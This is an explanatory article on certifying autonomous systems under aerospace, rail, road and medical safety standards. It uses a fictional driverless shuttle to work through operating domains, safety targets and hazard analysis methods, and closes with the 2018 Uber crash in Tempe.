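# Safety certification of autonomous systems: applying aerospace, transport and medical assurance standards

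## What safety certification is and what its standards assume

Safety certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an independent body, that a product meets its safety requirements. Airliners, railway signalling systems and many medical devices cannot enter service without it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes the aim in aerospace as ensuring that hardware, software and processes follow defined requirements and have a very low probability of failure. Certification applies only to a stated use in stated conditions.

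Engineers and regulators developed these methods for machines whose designers wrote down what the machine should do. Newer vehicles, aircraft and diagnostic tools contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The methods work better for these components at some steps of certification than at others.

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A town runs 20 driverless shuttles on a fixed 6 km route. They have a top speed of 30 km/h and average 20 km/h, and together they cover 1.2 million km a year, which takes 60,000 vehicle-hours. The target is fewer than one serious-injury collision per 10 million km. At 20 km/h that distance takes 500,000 hours, so the target is equivalent to fewer than 2×10⁻⁶ collisions per vehicle-hour. A fleet that only just met it would have one such collision about every eight years. Each shuttle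 has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain. This domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and traffic for which engineers designed the system. The ADS includes a neural network that learned to detect pedestrians from labelled images.

### From hazard to approval

The work starts with a hazard, which is a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm. One hazard for the shuttle is that it keeps moving when a person steps into its path. Engineers ask what could cause this and how bad the result would be, then use the answers to assign an integrity level, which sets how rigorous development must be. According to the glossary of The Air Current, an aviation news publication, aviation's levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no safety effect.

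Designers then add protections, such as a second, simpler obstacle sensor that can apply the shuttle's brakes on its own. Verification checks that the product meets its requirements, for example that the shuttle stops within the required distance. Validation checks that the requirements are the right ones, for example that this distance is short enough on a wet street outside a school. Engineers often draw the whole sequence as a V. The left arm descends from requirements for the complete vehicle to individual circuits and lines of code, the right arm climbs back up through tests, and every level on the left has a matching check on the right. This V-model remains central to civil aircraft certification, according to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026).

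The developer gathers the analyses and test results into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Independent reviewers then look for flaws in it. They need "justified confidence", a phrase the same paper takes from the safety researcher John McDermid and colleagues. A shuttle that would never hit anyone can still fail certification if there isn't enough evidence that it is safe.

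In practice the steps repeat, because a failed test may reveal a hazard that nobody had listed, and a protection can create new hazards. For example, a shuttle that brakes hard for a plastic bag may throw a standing passenger to the floor.

### The standards by sector

Each industry has its own family of standards for this work.

| Sector | Standard | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| General industry | IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems |
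| Aircraft | ARP4754B | Development of the aircraft and its systems |
| | ARP4761A | Methods of safety assessment |
| | DO-178C | Airborne software |
| | DO-254 | Airborne electronic hardware |
| Road | ISO 26262 | Functional safety of vehicle electrics and electronics |
| | ISO 21448 | Safety of the intended functionality |
| | UL 4600 | The safety case for vehicles that drive themselves |
| Rail | EN 50126 | Reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over the system's life |
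| | EN 50716 | Railway software |
| | EN 50129 | Electronic signalling systems and their safety case |
| Medical | ISO 14971 | Risk management for devices |
| | IEC 62304 | Life cycle of device software |

Two terms in the table matter a good deal for automated driving. Functional safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit or a software fault. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is freedom from unacceptable risk caused by a function that is inadequate for the situation, even though nothing has malfunctioned. If the shuttle's camera and computer work perfectly but the network misclassifies a child in a green costume as a bush, that is a SOTIF problem, which a standard written only for malfunctions would not cover.

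### Prescribed processes and stated goals

Most of the aircraft standards are a "means of compliance", which a regulator accepts as one way to meet a regulation, and are not themselves law. The regulation can be very short. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, reduces the main European rules for aircraft systems to one requirement, that the systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions.

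DO-178C turns that goal into a process, with 71 objectives for software at level A and 26 at level D. They cover plans, reviewed requirements, traceable code, tests and version control. For large airliners the usual target is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can measure such a rate by testing, and the regulator accepts disciplined development as a substitute. This is practical because a manufacturer knows in advance what to produce and an inspector can check whether it exists. But it works only to the extent that disciplined development prevents failures, and the grounds for believing that it does come from experience with one kind of software.

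Other standards set a goal and require the developer to argue that the system meets it. UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address and leaves the choice of methods to the developer. This approach can accommodate new technology, but it shifts a burden onto reviewers, who must tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one with fewer fixed requirements to check it against.

Paul, Prince and colleagues explore the same route for aviation in a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets out a way to assure learned avionics through three "Overarching Properties". The developers must have defined the right behaviour, the implementation must match that definition in foreseeable conditions, and anything extra in the implementation must have no unacceptable effect on safety. The third property looks hardest to show for a neural network, because nobody can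 identify which parts of it are extra.

The contrast is one of degree. ISO 26262 prescribes a long list of documents and activities, and it requires a safety case as well.

### Autonomous systems that classical methods could handle

Trains have run without drivers for more than four decades under methods of this kind. According to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a brief from UITP, the international public transport association, metro automation began in 1981, when the Port Island Line opened in Kobe, Japan. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one fully automated line, and these lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length.

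The association counts a system as a metro only if it has an exclusive right-of-way. This separation from cyclists and other traffic explains much of the success. The control software uses positions, speeds, routes and the state of the doors, and engineers can write down what it should do with each.

Engineers developed the safety software for Paris line 14, which opened in October 1998, using a mathematical technique called the B method. In this method, engineers first write a model of what the software must guarantee, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. They then refine the model in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into code, proving at each step that the guarantee still holds. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007) reports that over 110,000 lines of B models yielded 86,000 lines of Ada code, and that nobody found a bug after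 the proofs, either in testing or in service. This account comes from the website of Atelier B, the proof tool used on the project, so it is not independent. Still, the operator, RATP, continued to use formal methods. *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) calls the line a success and lists 15 computer-based interlocking systems, which prevent conflicting train routes, among the later installations. A B-method proof shows only that the code matches the model. It doesn't cover hazards outside the model, such as a passenger falling onto the track, which the platform doors are there to prevent.

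Aircraft operate in a less closed environment than metro trains, but on 15 May 2020 the FAA approved Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it when the pilot cannot. AOPA's *Piper first with Garmin Autoland approval* reports that the first approved model was the Piper M600/SLS. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists two more approved in 2020, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet.

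According to the aviation magazine Twin & Turbine, Autoland ranks nearby airports on criteria such as fuel on board, runway length, terrain and weather, using weights that the aircraft's manufacturer sets. For the M600, Piper set 5,000 feet as the ideal minimum runway length and 4,500 feet as acceptable if there was no other choice. An engineer who disagrees with the system's choice of airport can therefore trace that choice to a specific number. Autoland's operating environment is also limited, because it looks for an airport in its database with a GPS-guided approach.

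Garmin also had an unusual safety case. Automatic landing on airliners requires two or three sets of key equipment, which would have made the system too expensive for small aircraft. Garmin argued that once the pilot is incapacitated the flight will probably end badly anyway, so a less reliable system would still be a large improvement. The FAA and its European counterpart generally agreed, according to The Air Current, although neither Garmin nor the FAA would tell the publication which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

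On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet out of Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged by itself and landed the aircraft near Denver. The pilots were conscious, however, and had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes Garmin's confirmation that this was the system's first start-to-finish use in an actual emergency.

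The magazine describes Autoland as a tool for other emergencies, but the FAA-approved flight manual supplement limits its use to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The Air Current found that the designers had given little thought to a working crew. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the two crew members saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The supplement also doesn't mention that Autoland cannot break off a landing and try again. Garmin is now revisiting some of its assumptions. In October 2026, Daleo (2026) still counted only one recorded real-world activation in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. One success adds almost nothing to the statistical case for the system, which rests on analysis and flight tests. It is more useful as a check on the assumptions, because this first emergency broke one of them.

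So autonomy alone does not prevent certification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved, and sorts most of the difficulties into external ones, such as an unpredictable environment, and internal ones, which come from how developers build the system. Line 14 and Autoland largely avoid both kinds. The shuttle faces both. Its fixed route helps, but anyone can walk onto it, and the ADS must use a learned component to detect them.

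### Where learned components strain the standards

In 2019 two bodies that write aviation standards, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence. Its first publication was a "statement of concerns", SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), issued on 30 April as AIR6988. The announcement of EUROCAE's counterpart, *ER-022* (2021), describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The committee's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), condense the gaps to three: systems are engineered from data instead of from knowledge, humans cannot directly understand the resulting design, and the design's details do not trace directly to the functions that the aircraft needs.

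The first gap undermines the assumption that behaviour follows from written requirements. An engineer can specify how hard the shuttle should brake at a given distance, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the training images serve as part of the specification. If they contain no wheelchair users, a requirement is missing, and a reviewer who reads only the written requirements will not notice.

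Traceability is also harder to establish for a neural network. DO-178C requires links in both directions between requirements and code, so that developers can justify every line and find any that serves no requirement. A neural network's code is mostly generic arithmetic. Numerical weights, perhaps millions of them, determine its behaviour, and no single weight implements a requirement. Developers of conventional software also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, and treat unexercised code as a warning. An equivalent measure is of little use for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

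A trained network with frozen weights can be entirely repeatable on suitable hardware and still make errors, such as a detector missing the same wheelchair user every time. It is therefore misleading to attribute the problem to randomness, as some writers do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a trained network violates the assumption that the same input gives the same output, but it also quotes a better diagnosis, from a report on neural networks in aviation, that the link between requirements and implementation is statistical.

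The standards also suit products that rarely change. Line 14's safety software was still at version 1.0 in 2007, nine years after the line opened, and with so few revisions it is practical to do a new analysis for each one. But the shuttle's developer will want to retrain the network whenever the shuttles encounter something new. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, which makes it hard to argue that only one behaviour changed.

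Another assumption is that a trained human can take over when the machine cannot cope. ISO 26262 grades a hazard partly by how well a driver could regain control, and aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority. Driverless metros have long run without this fallback, but a train that stops on a closed track is usually safe. A driverless road shuttle creates a new hazard if it stops across a junction or in front of an ambulance.

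How much these problems matter depends on how much harm a failure could cause. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) found that a learned component can meet every applicable level D objective in the existing aircraft standards if it learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service. Level D does not require code-coverage measurements, which are ineffective for neural networks. The FAA has since agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a level D neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them.

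At higher levels, AIR6988 concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own, according to a summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues. As of August 2025, the committee's draft of a new standard went no higher than level C and covered only networks that do not learn in service. A pedestrian detector would belong above level C if nothing else could catch its mistakes, because a single missed detection could kill someone.

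## Defining the system, its operating conditions and its safety target

Before anyone looks for hazards, the developer must decide what the system includes, where it will operate and how safe it has to be. Reviewers judge all later evidence against these decisions, so a mistake here can make a well-tested product look safer than it is.

Besides the vehicle, the shuttle system relies on a map, a mobile-phone link and a control-room operator who can help when a shuttle gets stuck. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows this remote operator to order a stop, or to confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the shuttle is stationary, but not to drive. If a stopped shuttle cannot move off without that confirmation, the phone link is part of the system. The Commission therefore requires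 the test scenarios to include failures of remote help.

### A domain that engineers can test

The operational design domain defines where the system will operate, using limits that a test engineer can check. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a format for it that groups the conditions into three categories. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, road edges, surfaces and junctions. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

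The developer specifies which conditions the domain includes, excludes or includes only in some circumstances. The boundaries must be objective, so the developer should write "up to 10 mm of rain an hour", which anyone with a gauge can check, instead of "light rain", which two engineers can interpret differently. Engineers can then write test scenarios inside the domain, at its edge and outside it.

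The shuttle's domain might look like this:

- **Roads:** the mapped 6 km route and its stops, and no other road.
- **Speed:** up to 30 km/h.
- **Weather:** rain up to 10 mm an hour, visibility of at least 100 m, no snow or ice.
- **Light:** at least 10 lux at road level, from daylight or street lamps.
- **Other road users:** motor vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, who may cross anywhere.
- **At a limit:** stop at the next clear lay-by, or immediately if the shuttle cannot reach one safely.

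This list sets a minimum light level but no limit on glare, so a clear winter morning with the sun low over the eastbound stretch is inside the domain. Nothing in the list requires the shuttle to stop then, although its camera may be nearly blinded. The Commission's regulation gives low sun in the cameras as an example of a critical scenario, but the developer still has to notice that it applies to this route.

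ISO accepts that no practical definition will cover every condition a vehicle meets. It therefore separates the operational design domain, the conditions the automated driving system (ADS) is designed for, from the "target operational domain", the conditions where it will be used. If the target domain includes conditions outside the design domain, the vehicle needs additional protection.

### Domains narrowed only on paper

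This distinction matters most when a test goes badly. Suppose the pedestrian detector performs poorly in rain above 5 mm an hour. The developer can improve the detector or lower the rain limit from 10 mm to 5 mm an hour. Lowering the limit takes little work and is legitimate, provided the shuttles stop running in heavier rain. But if such rain falls during 2% of service and nothing stops the shuttles, the fleet will spend 1,200 of its 60,000 vehicle-hours a year outside its domain, and the safety case will contain no evidence about those hours.

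A limit is therefore useful only if something can detect that the vehicle has reached it. ISO 34503 does not cover this monitoring, but the Commission requires the ADS to recognise conditions that include rain, snow, fog, light intensity and road markings, and to anticipate when it is about to leave its domain. Monitoring cannot enforce some limits. If the developer excluded pedestrians who cross away from marked crossings, for example, the shuttle would detect the breach only when someone was already in the road.

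At the boundary the ADS must carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means stopping in the safest possible place while aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². From 30 km/h this takes about two seconds and 9 m. The ADS needs to anticipate the boundary because a stopped vehicle can itself be a hazard. A shuttle that detects thickening fog early can carry on to the next lay-by, but one that reacts only at the 100 m limit may have to stop on a bend.

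Sensor errors can also make a vehicle stop needlessly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows an automated parking system to carry on if a brief positioning error makes the vehicle appear to leave its domain and the system then confirms that it is still inside. A developer who wanted the same tolerance on a public road would have to limit how long the vehicle could keep driving before the system confirmed its position, since the shuttle travels about 8 m every second at top speed.

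### The input space of a learned component

Aviation engineers draw a second boundary around the learned component itself, whose input space is the set of inputs for which it has to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions at this level the "operational design domain", so the term can mean different things in aviation and road transport.

Engineers describe this space through physical parameters rather than pixels, because nearly every possible combination of pixels is meaningless noise. For a network that finds a runway in a camera image, the parameters might be the distance to the runway, the angle of approach, the height of the sun and the type of runway markings, each with a permitted range. Combinations matter as well as ranges, because a set of training images can include every band of every parameter and still miss most of the combinations. Six parameters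 divided into five bands each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations.

For the shuttle's pedestrian detector, the parameters would include a person's distance and height, how much of the body is hidden, the contrast between clothing and background, and the state of the camera. A dirty lens can take the detector outside its input space on a dry, bright day when the shuttle is well inside its operational design domain, so the shuttle has to monitor both boundaries.

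### How safe is safe enough

Aviation sets a fixed limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about 10% of these. *AMJ 25.1309*, a European advisory text, therefore set a limit for new designs of one serious accident from all systems per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. But nobody could check that total until they had analysed every system on the aircraft, so *AMJ 25.1309* "arbitrarily" assumed that an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

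According to Sassofia (2024), a training company, this level means that engineers do not expect the failure during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. A fixed rate is clear, and it doesn't become easier to meet when existing services are unsafe. But the reasoning behind this rate does not apply to the shuttle. The 10% share comes from aircraft with pilots, whose mistakes fall outside the budget for systems, whereas the ADS also drives the shuttle. A list of failure conditions would also omit cases where a detector misses a child although nothing has failed.

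British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Whoever creates the risk must keep adding protections until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Under it, a shuttle that met its safety target could still be unacceptable if a cheap extra sensor would halve the collision rate. The company that would pay for the sensor often also estimates its benefit, which is the test's weak point.

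French railways developed a rule that a new system, taken as a whole, must be at least as safe as an equivalent existing one. This suits a driverless metro because operators have long records from lines with drivers. The phrase "taken as a whole" permits trade-offs, so better collision protection can make up for slightly riskier doors. The strictness of the target depends heavily on which existing system the developer chooses, and a dangerous old bus service would give the shuttle a lenient one.

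In medicine, manufacturers weigh risk against benefit. A diagnostic tool that misses some tumours may be acceptable if patients are still better off with it. Garmin argued for Autoland in much the same way. This argument is harder to make for the shuttle, because the passengers get most of the benefit while pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk.

Another common proposal is that automated vehicles should be safer than the average driver. This is a weaker standard than it sounds, because a few dangerous drivers can greatly raise the average. Suppose all drivers cover the same distance, and 95 of every 100 have one collision per million km while the other five have 20. The average is then 1.95. An ADS with a rate of 1.9 would be safer than the average driver but still have almost twice the collision rate of 95% of drivers.

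### The competent and careful driver

The new UN rules avoid this problem by leaving bad drivers out of the comparison. The United Nations (2026) circulated draft Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, each manufacturer must show that its ADS matches or exceeds the safety of a human driver who is competent and careful. No accident database contains only such drivers, so each manufacturer has to work out what one would do.

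The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, is a proposed text for the accompanying guidance. It names two approaches. One uses a reference driver, a model with a set reaction time and braking strength. Engineers put the model and the ADS through the same scenario and compare the results.

For example, suppose the model driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 30 km/h, the vehicle travels 12.5 m before the brakes come on and another 5.8 m while braking, about 18 m in total. The Commission's 2022 regulation assumes that an automated vehicle starts emergency braking within 0.1 seconds and, if it carries standing passengers, reaches full braking 0.12 seconds later. Under those assumptions, the shuttle would stop in about 7 m. If a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead, the shuttle would stop in time, but the model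 driver would hit them. An ADS that reacts more slowly than the shuttle could therefore hit the same pedestrian and still match the model driver.

A careful human might also have avoided the collision by slowing to 15 km/h beside a row of parked cars. Even with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that driver would stop in about 8 m. The model's reaction time represents the driver's competence, but to represent care, engineers must also model how the driver chooses a speed.

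The behaviour-based approach starts from what good drivers do, such as slowing beside parked cars or leaving room for a cyclist, and tests whether the ADS does the same. The Commission's 2022 regulation contains requirements that would fit this approach. In town, an ADS travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h and an unobstructed cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. Such rules are easy to check, but a running child moves faster than 5 km/h, and above that speed the regulation no longer requires the ADS to avoid a collision in every case. An ADS could also pass every behavioural test and still injure people in situations the tests do not cover.

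The proposed guidance does not presume that either approach is better. It treats the careful driver as a general comparison that should work for any technology, and the choice of approach depends on the manufacturer's safety concept and argument. Manufacturers may combine the two, which seems sensible because they have different weaknesses. A reference driver is most useful in emergencies, where reaction time decides the outcome, and behavioural tests are most useful for the ordinary driving that prevents emergencies. Manufacturers must also explain how they allowed for national differences and select data about human drivers carefully.

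This flexibility means that two manufacturers could meet the same rule at different levels of safety. Britain faces a similar problem with its draft safety principles for automated vehicles. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the principles but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics. The UN guidance may supply some of that detail, but it was still a draft in September, when UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gave March 2027 as a possible adoption date.

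### Units and averages

The town set the shuttle's target per kilometre, but engineers also need it per hour because suppliers usually quote component failure rates per hour. Multiplying 10⁻⁷ collisions per km by the average speed of 20 km/h gives a target of 2×10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. If an engineer used the top speed of 30 km/h by mistake, the target would be 3×10⁻⁶, which is 50% too lenient.

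The choice of unit also affects comparisons between vehicles. The Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit for automated vehicles, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. For a coach travelling at 100 km/h, this equals one death per billion km. For the shuttle at 20 km/h, it equals one per 200 million km, so the shuttle could cause five times as many deaths per kilometre and still meet the limit.

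A benchmark from different roads can mislead in the same way. National figures include motorways, which have high speeds and almost no pedestrians, while the shuttle's route has low speeds and many pedestrians. The Commission therefore defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. For the shuttle, the closest match would be buses on the same streets. But a single bus route may have only one serious collision in several years, which is too few for a reliable rate. The developer therefore has to add data from other towns and argue that their streets are similar enough.

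Even a correct average does not show when the danger occurs. MathPages, a website on mathematics, compares two aircraft systems on ten-hour flights. One has a constant failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The other has a rate of 2×10⁻⁸ per hour for the first half hour and zero after that. Both average 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the second system's rate is 20 times that average during the first half hour. The shuttle's risk could be similarly concentrated if low sun blinded its camera when children were walking to school.

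A system can also meet an average target while making one group of people less safe. Suppose that minibuses with human drivers used to run on the shuttle's route and had 20 serious-injury collisions per 100 million km, four of them with cyclists. The shuttles have nine over the same distance, eight of them with cyclists. They meet their target and have cut the total by more than half, but doubled the number of collisions with cyclists. The developer can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each group, for example that cyclists must be no worse off than they were with the minibuses. However, each separate limit concerns a rarer event, so checking it takes more driving.

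## Finding the hazards

Once the developer has set the shuttle's operating conditions and safety target, analysts list the ways it could hurt someone. They usually combine several methods, because each starts from a different description of the system and overlooks different things. One hazard, in which the shuttle does not stop for a person crossing the road, is enough to show this.

### Starting from the functions

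In a functional hazard assessment, analysts ask what would happen if each function of the vehicle went wrong. They need only a list of functions, so they can do the assessment before anyone has chosen a sensor or a brake. They apply guide words to each function. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which covers a driverless vehicle in a depot, uses four: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. Untimely action needs a guide word too, so the shuttle's worksheet for "brake for a person in the path" also has a row for lateness.

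| Guide word | What the shuttle does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Does not brake | Hits the person at up to 30 km/h |
| Less than intended | Brakes too gently | Hits the person at a lower speed |
| More than intended | Brakes at full force for someone waiting on the pavement | A standing passenger falls |
| Too late | Starts braking one second late | Travels about 8 m further before slowing |
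| Intermittent | Brakes, releases the brakes, then brakes again | The person thinks the shuttle is giving way and steps out |

The harm also depends on the situation. The depot analysis covers each hazard at two speed ranges, below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, and in areas with and without pedestrian restrictions. Engineers later use such details to grade the hazard.

The method's main weakness is that analysts don't examine functions missing from the list. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) analyses SimLingo, a driving system that accepts instructions in ordinary language. One of the five functions it lists is rejecting dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse when someone is behind the vehicle. An analyst who copied the list from a conventional ADS would not consider what happens if that function fails.

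### Working down from the hazard and up from the parts

The worksheet shows what could go wrong but not why. To find the causes, analysts often draw a fault tree, starting with the hazard at the top and working down through the combinations of events that could cause it. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) traces the method to Bell Laboratories' work on the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s.

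The shuttle fails to brake if the brakes do not respond or if they receive no command, so the top of the tree is an OR gate. They receive no command only if the ADS misses the person and the backup obstacle sensor does too, which is an AND gate. Suppose the ADS misses one person in 10,000, the backup sensor misses one in 100, and the brakes fail to respond once in a million times. If the two misses are independent, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities:

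10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

The OR gate adds, which is accurate enough for such small numbers:

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ = 2×10⁻⁶ per crossing

If each shuttle has to brake for someone once every ten hours, the failure rate is 2×10⁻⁷ per hour. Even if every failure seriously injured someone, this hazard would account for only a tenth of the target of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour.

The tree shows which failures can cause the hazard alone, here brake failure, and which do so only in combination. It also shows how much the total depends on the combined failures being independent. Suppose heavy rain degrades both sensors, so that the backup misses one in ten of the people the ADS misses. The AND gate then gives 10⁻⁵, and the total rises to 1.1×10⁻⁶ per hour, more than half the target. The ADS figure is also the hardest to defend, because a detector's miss rate depends on who is crossing and in what light, whereas a brake supplier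 can test thousands of identical valves.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the vehicle. For the shuttle's camera, one entry might be that it freezes and keeps sending its last image. The image looks valid, so the detector keeps reporting an empty road. An analyst working down a fault tree could easily stop at "ADS misses the person" and never think of a frozen camera. The remedy is simple once someone has thought of the failure. The camera can number its images, and the ADS can stop the shuttle when the number stops changing.

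FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so it is weak at finding hazards caused by combinations of failures. For example, an analyst may rate a failed backup sensor as minor because it has no immediate effect on the shuttle, even though nothing would then protect the next person the ADS fails to detect.

ISO 26262 requires developers to determine hazards systematically. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) points out that a note in the standard lists FMEA and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a guide-word method common in the process industries, as suitable support. Both methods suit vehicles whose accidents start with a deviation or a fault.

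### Accidents in which no part fails

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, instead starts from how a system is controlled. As summarised in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), its premise is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that are each working as designed.

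The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For the shuttle, the ADS controls the brakes and motor, and the remote operator can stop the shuttle or confirm its manoeuvres. Next, the analyst looks for ways each control action could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) provides a checklist for this step, which covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen and writes a constraint to prevent it.

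An example of "stopped early" is the shuttle releasing its brakes too soon near a pedestrian. A woman steps off the kerb, the shuttle slows, and she hesitates to let it pass. The ADS detects a stationary person at the edge of the lane and releases the brakes just as she decides that the shuttle is giving way and walks on. The sensors, software and brakes all meet their requirements, so neither an FMEA nor a fault tree of component failures would contain this case. A suitable constraint is that the shuttle must not speed up again until she has crossed or moved back from the road.

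A remote operator can also approve a manoeuvre based on outdated video. Suppose a shuttle has stopped behind a parked van and proposes to drive round it. The operator sees a clear road and confirms, but the video is two seconds old and a man has since walked out from behind the van. The constraint is that the ADS must check the path again after it receives the confirmation.

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it cannot show whether the shuttle meets a numerical target. The analysis also omits any controller left off the diagram, and it gives little help with the many conditions in which a working detector might fail to recognise someone.

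### The search for triggering conditions

ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. An adult crossing a dry road at noon is probably a known, safe scenario. A child crossing in front of a camera blinded by low sun is an unsafe one, and it becomes known once an engineer thinks of it or a test reveals it. The developer tries to reduce the known unsafe scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its operating domain, and the unknown ones by searching for them.

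Engineers search mainly for triggering conditions, the features of a scenario that set off hazardous behaviour in a system with no faults. They can start from the technology and ask what is hard for each sensor and algorithm. For example, a detector trained mostly on upright walkers may miss someone crouching to pick up a phone. They can also start from the route and ask what happens there, such as schoolchildren crossing in a group or teenagers jumping in front of the shuttle to make it stop, a foreseeable misuse that the standard also covers.

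Conditions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and they may coincide more often than they would by chance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which bases its risk assessment on hazard scenarios, therefore requires the joint distribution of all the parameters to evaluate the remaining risk. Suppose low sun affects 2% of the shuttles' hours and children cross during 5%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.1% of hours, or 60 of the fleet's 60,000 vehicle-hours a year. But if the sun is low only when children are crossing on their way to school, they coincide in 2% of hours, or 1,200 vehicle-hours a year.

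### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A developmental automated driving system (ADS) was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the ADS detected as the car approached her at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

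| Seconds before impact | How the ADS classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Travelling along the next lane or stationary |
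| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

The ADS detected her early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian and could measure their speed. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

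Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the ADS time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the ADS could not avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s², and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to reduce an impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the woman.

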